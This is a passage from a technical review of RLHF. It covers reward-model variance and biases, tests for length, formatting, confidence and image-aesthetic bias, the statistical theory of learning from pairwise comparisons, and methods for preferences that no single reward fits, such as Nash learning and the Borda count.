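Razin and colleagues proved a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. A hundredfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6, even if the reward model ranks outputs perfectly.

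Multiplying B's scores by ten would give the same gaps as A's, so the team put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling cannot help a reward model that scores sensible text far above gibberish and gives nearly equal scores to the replies the generator actually produces. Since those replies differ between generators, the same reward model can give widely spaced scores to one generator's replies and nearly equal scores to another's.

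To test the theory, the team took the ArmoRM scores it treated as the true reward and moved them closer together without changing any ranking. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five in the earlier table. It raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across the set, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The set was small and included the deliberately low-variance model, so the exact correlations matter less than their direction.

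High reward variance does not guarantee that training will improve the true reward either. In a second experiment, a public reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every generator and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Low variance does not hurt best-of-N sampling, which uses only the ranking of outputs. This is probably one reason benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

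### Biases in text and how to expose them

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that people choose the longer reply in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. In reward models trained on such data, this mild tendency becomes a strong link between length and score. Longer replies are sometimes better, so a test for length bias has to hold the content fixed. One way is to score a correct answer, pad it with sentences that add nothing, and score it again.

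Formatting is easier to isolate, because a program can strip out headings, bold text and bullet points without changing the words. If the score drops sharply on prompts that never needed formatting, the reward model is scoring appearance. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench measures the combined effect of length and formatting.

RM-Bench does not vary confidence, so developers need their own answer pairs to test whether a reward model favours confident answers. They can write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in a confident and a hedged version, and check whether the model scores the confident incorrect answer above the hedged correct one. A reward model can also be biased toward hedged answers, since InstructGPT's labellers rewarded hedging.

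### Biases in pictures

Developers can test how a reward model responds to colour and detail by raising the saturation or sharpness of one good picture in steps and scoring each version. The score should stop rising before the picture looks unnatural. *MIRA* (2025) used GPT-4o to compare pictures with a checklist that included overly vivid colours, extreme sharpening and missing texture. Developers can use the same checklist to inspect a reward model's highest-scoring pictures by eye.

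Prompts for a crude crayon drawing or a deliberately ugly room can show whether a reward model favours photorealism and polish over what the prompt asks for. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tested reward models on prompts for unconventional aesthetics. HPSv3 sometimes did worse than chance at picking the image that fitted the prompt, and most of the reward models did worse than the CLIP and BLIP models they started from. The original models could pick the right image, so preference training evidently made the reward models favour conventional aesthetics even when the prompt asked for something else. Labelling rules may contribute to this bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a dataset whose annotators had to put image quality ahead of match to the prompt.

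Comparison with the starting model also exposed a bias towards attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) compared scores for edited versions of face photographs, all with the caption "a photo of a face". Reward models trained on human preferences favoured the more attractive versions, but CLIP, from which many of them are fine-tuned, did not. Fine-tuning can also damage more general abilities. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that HPSv3 is substantially worse at understanding images than the vision-language model it came from.

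### Correcting a style bias

Wang and colleagues reduced the bias in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model without collecting new data. They sampled many slightly different versions of the trained network's weights and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. If versions that fit a certain pair better also do better on Hard items, counting that pair more heavily in training should improve Hard accuracy. The team calculated how heavily to count each pair, aiming for better results on Hard and worse ones on Easy, and retrained the model.

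| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| After | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, averaged over five training runs. The reward model relied less on style but became no better at judging content, as the Normal and overall scores show. The team chose the weights using RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the fairer check, and that score fell slightly. A second version, with separate targets for each subject, raised the overall RM-Bench score to 68.6 but lowered RewardBench 2 to 73.1.

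Reweighting is attractive when new labels can't be collected, but better data can help far more. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 86.5% on Hard items while also scoring 97.0% on Easy ones.

### A checklist before training

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Score held-out pairs with new prompts | Accuracy below the rate at which two labellers agree |
| Have people compare fresh replies from the generator | Accuracy far below the held-out figure |
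| Run a public benchmark | A low score in a domain the generator will be used for |
| Score several outputs per prompt from the generator | Nearly equal scores for outputs that people find clearly different |
| Pick the best of 16 outputs by score | People do not prefer it to a random one |
| Pad a correct reply, or strip its formatting | Padding raises the score, or plain text loses heavily |
| Pair a hedged right answer with a confident wrong one | The wrong answer wins |
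| Raise a picture's saturation and sharpness in steps | The score keeps rising after the picture looks unnatural |
| Ask for a crude or flat style | A polished, photorealistic picture wins |
| Compare an image reward model with its starting model | The starting model is better at matching pictures to prompts |
| Swap the order of outputs shown to a pairwise judge | The verdict changes |

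## What changes when comparisons replace a given reward

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment returns a true reward for each action, and its theorems bound how many attempts a learner needs to find a good policy. In RLHF, the true reward is whatever makes people prefer one output to another, and nobody observes it directly. Since 2023, theorists have worked out which guarantees still hold in this setting and what they require.

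### What the theory assumes

| Standard theory | RLHF in practice |
|---|---|
| The learner observes a reward after every action | A person compares two finished outputs, which gives one bit |
| The learner explores, and every new attempt earns a true reward | The generator produces new outputs, but a reward model scores them |
| The goal is the highest expected return | The goal is a high hidden score, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model |
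| The environment responds in unknown, often random ways | Writing a token simply adds it to the text |

The last row makes RLHF easier than the textbook problem. A robot has to learn what happens when it moves its arm, but a language model doesn't have to learn what happens when it writes a word. The difficulties come from the other three rows.

### A whole output as one action, or token by token

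Most theory treats a complete reply as a single action, because writing a token has no uncertain consequences. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give this justification in *The Importance of Online Data*. The problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the reply) and receives one payoff. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so no method can learn the value of each one separately. The theory has to assume that replies share features, and that a judgement of one reply gives information about others.

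In the token-by-token view, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each token is an action with its own reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse both views. For the second, they apply the Bradley-Terry model to the totals:

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{h}r(s_h,a_h)-\sum_{h}r(s'_h,a'_h)\Big)$$

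Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are trajectories, meaning complete runs of states and actions. A label depends only on the two sums. If a reply earns 2 points in total, comparing finished replies cannot show whether one word earned both points or all the words contributed equally.

For a single reply to a single prompt, the two views have the same best policy, because the tokens fully determine the reply. They differ when something other than the generator affects the outcome, such as a search result or the user's next message. A good decision can then lead to a bad conversation, so the theory has to distinguish the quality of a decision from the quality of the conversation that follows. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the bandit view and leaves the token-level and multi-turn cases as open questions.

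### What comparisons can and cannot identify

The most general answer to whether comparisons make learning harder comes from Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. Their learner acts in an environment that returns no rewards. It can instead query a comparison oracle, a stand-in for human evaluators. Given two trajectories, the oracle returns 1 (the first is better) with probability

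$$\sigma\big(r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_2)\big)$$

and 0 otherwise. Here $r^*$ is the hidden reward and $\sigma$ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The logistic function is one possible link. The learner may only submit trajectories that it has actually produced, since people may be unable to judge artificial ones, such as random pixels.

The paper assumes that the link is known and that its slope never falls below some positive number $\alpha$. Two small examples show that both conditions are needed.

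For the first, take three outcomes and suppose that unlimited data has settled how often people prefer each to the others. They choose the first over the second 70% of the time, the second over the third 80% of the time, and the first over the third 90.3% of the time. Two explanations fit these figures perfectly:

| Link | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic function | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
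| A link that turns gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 into 70%, 80% and 90.3% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Now the learner must choose between an action that always leads to the second outcome and one that leads to the first outcome 61% of the time and the third 39% of the time. The certain outcome is worth 0 either way. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other, so the best action depends on the link, and more comparisons will not reveal which link is right. (The proof as printed has the 61% and 39% the other way round, which makes the certain outcome better under both links. Swapping them repairs it.)

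In the second example, people never make mistakes. They always choose the first outcome over the other two, and the second over the third. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the first and third outcomes is worth −0.25 in one case and 0.25 in the other, so again the learner cannot tell whether to take it over the second outcome. Some noise in people's choices is therefore useful, because the rate at which they disagree is the only evidence of how much better one outcome is than another.

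Neither problem would matter if the generator could always give the best reply to every prompt, since it would need only the order of the replies. But the size of the gaps between their rewards matters when chance affects the outcome. It also matters under a KL penalty, because training must then weigh a higher score against moving further from the reference model. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry reward model assume they know the link between reward gaps and preferences. If that assumption is wrong, the reward model can rank every pair correctly and still lead to the wrong trade-off.

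### Turning comparisons back into rewards

When the two conditions hold, Wang and colleagues can reuse existing reinforcement learning algorithms. They put a preference-to-reward interface between the algorithm and the people. The algorithm submits a trajectory and receives a number, as if the environment had returned a reward. The interface works as follows:

1. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and runs a random policy once to get a baseline trajectory $\tau_0$.
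2. When the algorithm submits a trajectory $\tau$, the interface checks whether it has labelled $\tau$ before. If so, it returns the same label.
3. If not, it checks how far the remaining candidates disagree about $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$. If they all agree to within a small tolerance, it returns the value from any of them, and no person is involved.
4. If they disagree by more than that, people compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. The interface takes the share who chose $\tau$ and finds the reward gap that would produce it. With the logistic link, a share of 73% gives a gap of about 1.
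5. It discards every candidate that fits the labels collected so far too poorly, and returns the new label.

All labels are relative to the same baseline, which fixes the constant that comparisons alone do not determine. Early trajectories need many human judgements, but later ones need few or none because the remaining candidates agree about most of what the algorithm tries.

The guarantee applies to algorithms that tolerate small errors in the reward. Suppose that an algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after $C(\epsilon,\delta)$ episodes, even if every reward it receives is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. With the interface attached, it finds an equally good policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, using

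$$C(\epsilon,\delta)\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\epsilon)^2}\right)\ \text{human comparisons}$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how complicated the set of candidate rewards is. It is roughly the number of times that candidates can still differ on a new trajectory after matching on all the earlier ones. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, $d$ is close to the number of features.

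The formula follows from the procedure, in which people judge about $d$ trajectories and each trajectory takes a number of comparisons proportional to $d/(\alpha^2 g(\epsilon)^2)$. The slope enters the formula because the interface infers a reward from a share of votes. Where the link is flat, a small error in the share becomes a large error in the reward. Halving the error in a share takes four times as many votes.

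### Episodes are not queries

The theorem counts episodes (environment samples) separately from queries (human judgements). Learning from comparisons needs no more episodes than learning from rewards, and the only extra data it needs is the queries.

Wang and colleagues describe the number of queries as independent of the number of episodes, which is true in the sense that an algorithm that needs more episodes does not automatically need more human judgements. But in a small problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, one standard algorithm needs about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ queries, and the number of queries is often larger. The independence also requires an algorithm that is already robust. The paper shows how to make any algorithm robust to errors of size $1/C$, but with $g=1/C$ the formula gives a number of queries that grows with the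 square of the number of episodes.

The procedure also requires many independent judgements of the same pair, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one labeller. A second algorithm in the paper avoids this by fitting candidate rewards directly to single comparisons. In one family of problems, its query bound grows linearly rather than cubically with the complexity of the reward, but it also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

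### The cost of a flat slope

The factor $1/\alpha^2$ looks harmless until one works it out. The slope of the logistic function at a gap of $x$ is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$:

| Gap in score | People who choose the better output | Slope | 1 / slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

If the gap between two outputs can be as large as 10, the theorem's bound includes a factor of nearly 500 million, because large gaps are hard to estimate from votes. At a gap of 10, about one person in 22,000 picks the worse output, and at a gap of 11, about one in 60,000. A thousand votes would probably be unanimous in both cases, so we could not tell the two gaps apart.

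Chen and colleagues point out that large gaps arise whenever one answer is plainly right and another plainly wrong. The theorem allows total rewards of up to $H$, the number of steps, so its worst-case slope shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst case, since a learner does not have to use its queries on lopsided comparisons.

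### Comparing with a better opponent

The conjecture has held up well. Chen and colleagues traced the exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed to how several earlier methods chose which replies to compare. These methods paired a reply from the current generator with one from the reference model. Once the generator has improved, its reply wins nearly every time, whether it is excellent or merely decent, so the labels stop being informative.

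Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent in stages. It trains a generator to beat the reference model, makes the result the new opponent, and repeats. Even against a weak opponent, each stage gains at least a constant amount of reward, so the number of stages only has to match the reward range $R_{\max}$. The algorithm also explores differently. Earlier methods favoured replies that might have a high reward, while SE-POPO favours replies that might have a high probability of beating the opponent, which comparisons measure directly. The number of comparisons needed is

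$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}}{\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is now the number of features that determine people's preferences. A seventh power is still steep. For a range of 10 it comes to 10 million, well below 485 million but far more than any developer would want to pay for. The result matters because it shows that the exponential was a fault of the methods and not a property of comparisons.

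Deliberate exploration brought a modest gain in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After three rounds, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for the same procedure without deliberate exploration. An existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences. In a separate test, the choice of opponent made a larger difference. After the third round, a generator trained on pairs of its own replies beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for one trained on comparisons with the starting model's replies.

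Comparing the generator's replies with each other is not enough, however. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible outputs, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. An earlier method measures uncertainty relative to the good output and explores by producing the output with the highest uncertainty. If it does not sample the good output early on, it keeps producing the two bad ones and comparing them with each other, which cannot reduce the uncertainty about how either compares with the good one. With probability of at least 16%, the method remains far from the best policy for $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. For $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

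A fixed opponent fails in the opposite way. Suppose the reference model nearly always produces a terrible output, and the generator must choose between a good output and a slightly better one. Both beat the terrible output almost every time, so the comparisons barely help to tell them apart. Li and Yan instead compare the current generator with the version from the previous round, which keeps the opponent close in quality and still directs comparisons at what has changed. They proved that the regret is polynomial in every parameter, but only for a finite list of outputs and no prompts.

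Two papers from September 2026 extend this to general sets of reward functions. Both bound the regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, pair the output that currently looks best with an optimistic challenger. The exponential factor survives only in a term that grows with the logarithm of $T$. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both outputs together. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, their regret is

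$$\tilde O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{T}{\sigma'(0)}}+\kappa\,d^{3}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope. The first term contains only the slope at zero, which is 1/4, because a learner that is doing well compares outputs that are both close to the best, and these are close to each other. In the long run, then, comparisons are as statistically efficient as observed rewards.

With ten features and score gaps of up to 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is then larger than the first until $T$ reaches about a trillion. The algorithm may do better than its upper bound, and in simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 options it did at least as well as its competitors. But the theorem alone gives no reason to expect it to learn efficiently from the tens of thousands of comparisons that RLHF projects usually collect.

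### When people have already made the comparisons

All these results assume that people are available throughout training and that the algorithm chooses what they judge. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this online version of RLHF as a loop that samples two answers from the current policy, gets a preference between them, refits the reward model and updates the policy. Bai and colleagues' weekly updates at Anthropic came fairly close to this loop, but InstructGPT's final step used a fixed reward model to score every rollout.

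Wang and colleagues explain that if the reward model is fitted first, the comparisons have to cover everything the generator might produce, because nobody knows before training which outputs it will produce. Without a good dataset to start from, collecting those comparisons is at least as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem. Their interface avoids this by letting the algorithm's own attempts determine what people judge. However, it would be very hard to use with large networks because it has to search all the reward functions that still fit the data for the two that differ most.

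Zhu and colleagues studied the case that developers usually face, with a fixed set of comparisons and no more to come. They assume a reward of the form $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood to $n$ comparisons gives an error of at most

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$$

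Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the features of the two outputs in pair $i$. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that error in a direction counts only to the extent that the compared outputs differ in that direction. For example, if no pair differed in humour, the weight on humour could be very wrong and the measured error would still be small.

Such errors do no harm on held-out pairs from the same source, but they matter once a generator optimizes for the highest score. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with only four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons the data contains.

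For example, suppose people compared a solid reply with a standard one 1,000 times and preferred the solid reply 900 times. Its score is then log 9, or about 2.2, above the standard reply's. Suppose also that a strange reply appeared in only one comparison and won. Maximum likelihood estimation sets the strange reply's score as high as the model allows, so a generator that maximizes the score will produce that reply.

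The remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the least favourable reward function that is still consistent with the data. In the example, a 95% range for the solid reply runs from about 2.0 to 2.4. For the strange one it starts at about −3.7, so the pessimistic learner prefers the solid reply. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Its general guarantee is the error bound above multiplied by a coverage coefficient:

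$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\big\|$$

In this formula, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The coefficient is large when the best outputs differ from the usual ones in ways that the comparisons barely tested. Pessimism therefore needs data about good outputs, since no method can reliably find an excellent reply of a kind that nobody has judged, but it does not need data about every possible output.

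The flat slope is a problem here too, because the full version of the bound divides by the slope at the largest possible score. Lopsided comparisons are therefore a poor basis for a reward model, whether people make them before or during training.

### How a KL penalty helps

Computing a worst case over reward functions is impractical for a neural network, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model is already a rough substitute.

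Song and colleagues made this precise for comparisons between outputs of the reference model. They define coverage as the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that a policy can reach. Global coverage limits this ratio for every policy, which is a severe requirement. If the reference model gives some reply a probability of one in a million, a policy that always writes that reply has a ratio of a million. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that local coverage is enough for RLHF with rollouts, while DPO, which trains on the fixed pairs alone, needs global coverage. RLHF can rely on local coverage because fresh rollouts, which need no new human labels, allow training to measure and control how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

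A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio, because the divergence is an average. A reply that the generator writes 1% of the time adds only 0.1 to the divergence even if it is 22,000 times more probable than under the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially in this way, and their theorem has to assume that the ratio stays reasonable.

The guarantees are much better if the goal is to maximise the penalised score. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, start from the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy never makes a reply more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times more or less probable than the reference model does. It therefore still tries every reply the reference model would, so the learner doesn't need deliberate exploration or pessimism. A learner that acts on its current estimate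 as if it were correct has regret that grows with $\log T$, whereas without the penalty even the best method's regret grows with $\sqrt T$. From fixed data, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, provided that the data covers the best policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that total regret stays bounded however long learning continues, under conditions that rule out policies that are only negligibly worse than the best.

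These results are consistent with the finding that comparisons with the reference model are uninformative, even though Wu and colleagues' algorithm makes such comparisons. Limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the slope above 0.19, so no comparison is lopsided. The exponential instead appears in a constant factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for a $\beta$ of 1 and 22,000 for a $\beta$ of 0.1. The target is also easier, because a policy can be nearly optimal by this measure and still fall well short of the best replies if those replies are far from what the reference model writes.

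### Is it harder?

An algorithm that learns from comparisons needs as many episodes as one given the true reward, provided the link between rewards and preferences is known and people are available during training. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) explains why for the penalised problem. The objective and the best policy are the same with either kind of feedback, and only the evidence about the reward differs.

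Learning from comparisons takes more human effort than learning from direct rewards, and how much more depends mainly on which pairs are compared. Comparisons between outputs of similar quality are nearly as useful as direct rewards, but they can be almost useless when one output is much better than the other. This supports collecting new comparisons of the latest generator's replies, as Bai and colleagues did.

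The most fundamental difference is that learning from comparisons also requires a known rule connecting scores to choices, which standard reinforcement learning does not need. More data cannot make up for a wrong rule, and we cannot tell from the mathematics whether real labellers follow the logistic function, the rule assumed here.

RLHF as developers usually practise it is harder than the textbook version largely because people stop comparing outputs before the generator starts to change, and less because the feedback consists of comparisons. A learner with a fixed set of true rewards would also know little about actions missing from the data, and Zhu and colleagues took the idea of pessimism from research on that problem.

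## When no single reward fits people's preferences

A group's choices may not fit any single set of scores, even when each person in the group is perfectly consistent. Most guarantees for learning from comparisons don't cover this case, because they assume that every output has one true score and that people's choices follow from it.

### A cycle among three raters

Suppose that three raters rank three outputs:

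| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three raters compare outputs A, B and C. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, so the group's preferences form a cycle. No single reward can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses an equivalent example to show that pooling people's choices can create a cycle that no individual's preferences contain.

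Fitting a Bradley-Terry model sets the scores so that each output's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Here every output wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one, and more labels from these raters would not correct the error.

Pooling causes some cycles, but *REBEL* (2024) notes that they also arise when people judge different pairs by different features, such as accuracy for one pair and tone for the next. It adds that cycles become much more likely as the number of possible outputs grows.

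### The von Neumann winner

A cycle leaves no single best output, but there is still a policy that no other policy beats. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang and colleagues make this policy, the von Neumann winner, the goal when preferences fit no reward:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers an output drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. Such a policy always exists, and it wins at least half the time against any other policy. In voting theory, it is called a maximal lottery.

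For the three raters, suppose a policy produces A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rates are:

- against A: $\tfrac12+\tfrac{c-b}{6}$
- against B: $\tfrac12+\tfrac{a-c}{6}$
- against C: $\tfrac12+\tfrac{b-a}{6}$

The three fractions after the halves add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative. Only the equal mixture, which produces each output a third of the time, gives no opponent an advantage.

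Even when a true reward exists, the von Neumann winner may not maximise it. Suppose one action always leads to an outcome worth 0, and another leads to an outcome worth 3 with probability 60% and one worth −10 with probability 40%. The second action's expected reward is −2.2, but under the Bradley-Terry model people would prefer its outcome to the first action's 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the von Neumann winner and maximising reward are equivalent when actions have no random consequences, as when a language model writes a single reply.

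### A game between two policies

When preferences are based on a hidden reward, Wang and colleagues convert comparisons into rewards. For general preferences, they convert the problem into a game between two players, each acting in its own copy of the environment without observing the other's. At the end, the first player's reward is the probability that people prefer its trajectory to the second player's, and the second player's reward is one minus that probability. They proved that in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, both players' policies are von Neumann winners.

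The game is easiest to solve when people judge only the final state, which for a language model is the finished reply. Each player runs an existing learning algorithm designed for rewards that may change between episodes. After each episode, a person compares the two final states, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If each algorithm's regret after $K$ episodes is at most $B\sqrt K$, then $16B^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find a policy that no opponent beats more than $(1+\epsilon)/2$ of the time. However, this method needs a human judgement for every episode.

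### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) adapted this goal to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two replies and outputs the probability that a random person prefers the first. This model can output 67% for every step of a cycle. Its ideal output also doesn't depend on which other replies were in the training data, whereas a reply's Bradley-Terry score depends on which replies people compared it with.

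Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better. To adapt their example, suppose that 34 of 100 raters share rater 1's ranking and 33 share each of the others. A now wins 50.5% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and C wins 49.5%. A generator that maximises only the fitted reward would always produce A, although 66 of the 100 raters prefer C to A. The von Neumann winner produces A and C 34% of the time each and B 32% of the time.

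The usual KL penalty removes most of this difference. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model produces the three outputs equally often, a model trained with ordinary RLHF would produce A about 38% of the time, B about 33% and C about 29%, because the fitted scores are so close. The problem is more serious when the scores are far apart and still wrong.

Finding the equilibrium takes some care. If a generator only learns to beat its current self, it may move from A to C, then to B, and back to A. Many algorithms for games converge only on average, so developers would have to store a mixture of past models. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, avoids this by using a blend of the current policy and the reference model as the opponent:

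$$\bar\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\bar\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. After $T$ steps, the latest policy is within a KL divergence of $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ of the equilibrium of the penalised game. With $\beta=0.1$, about 8,000 steps guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each reply, not neural networks.

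For language models, they used a policy-gradient version and tested it on summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. They varied how much weight the SFT model had in the opponent:

| Weight of the SFT model in the opponent | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
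| 100% (SFT model only) | 14.8% |

The 59.8% is the best result from eight settings, and the neighbouring settings gave results much closer to 50%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that Nash learning is superior, since the preference model and reward model may differ in quality. The collapse in the last rows is much clearer, and it fits the theoretical finding that comparisons with a weak, fixed opponent soon stop being informative.

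### Later algorithms

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) presents SPPO, another method for finding the von Neumann winner. SPPO samples several replies per prompt and estimates how often each beats the others. It then trains the generator so that the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one is proportional to the reply's win rate minus one half.

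Direct Nash Optimization has a similar theory, but its practical version is much closer to DPO. In each round, the generator writes several replies, and a stronger model rates them along with a reply of its own. The generator then trains on pairs with widely different ratings. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented it with GPT-4o as the stronger model. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

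These gains are weak evidence that game theory helps. GPT-4o was also the judge, and each result comes from a single run. More fundamentally, each reply is rated with a single number, so the training pairs for a prompt can never form a cycle. In separate tests, leaving out either GPT-4o's own replies or the pairs carried over from earlier rounds lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues also cite a result of 44.7% for a similar model trained with SimPO, which assumes one score per reply, but that result came from a different judge and opponent.

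### Hidden differences and the Borda count

A single score can also mislead when preferences contain no cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

They imagine a college-admissions chatbot deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. Using invented numbers, say the grant information is worth 10 to a low-income user and 0 to a high-income user, while other content is worth 0 to a low-income user and 1 to a high-income user. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 2, against 0.8 for the other content. But if users choose whichever benefits them more, the other content wins 80% of comparisons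 and gets the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when every pair of outputs appears equally often in the data, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each output wins against the others. The fit matches each output's predicted wins to its actual wins, and a higher score means more predicted wins, so outputs that win more often get higher scores.

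The Borda count can even overrule a majority that agrees with the average benefit. Another invented case has two groups of raters:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 60% of raters | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Benefit to 40% of raters | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average benefit | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

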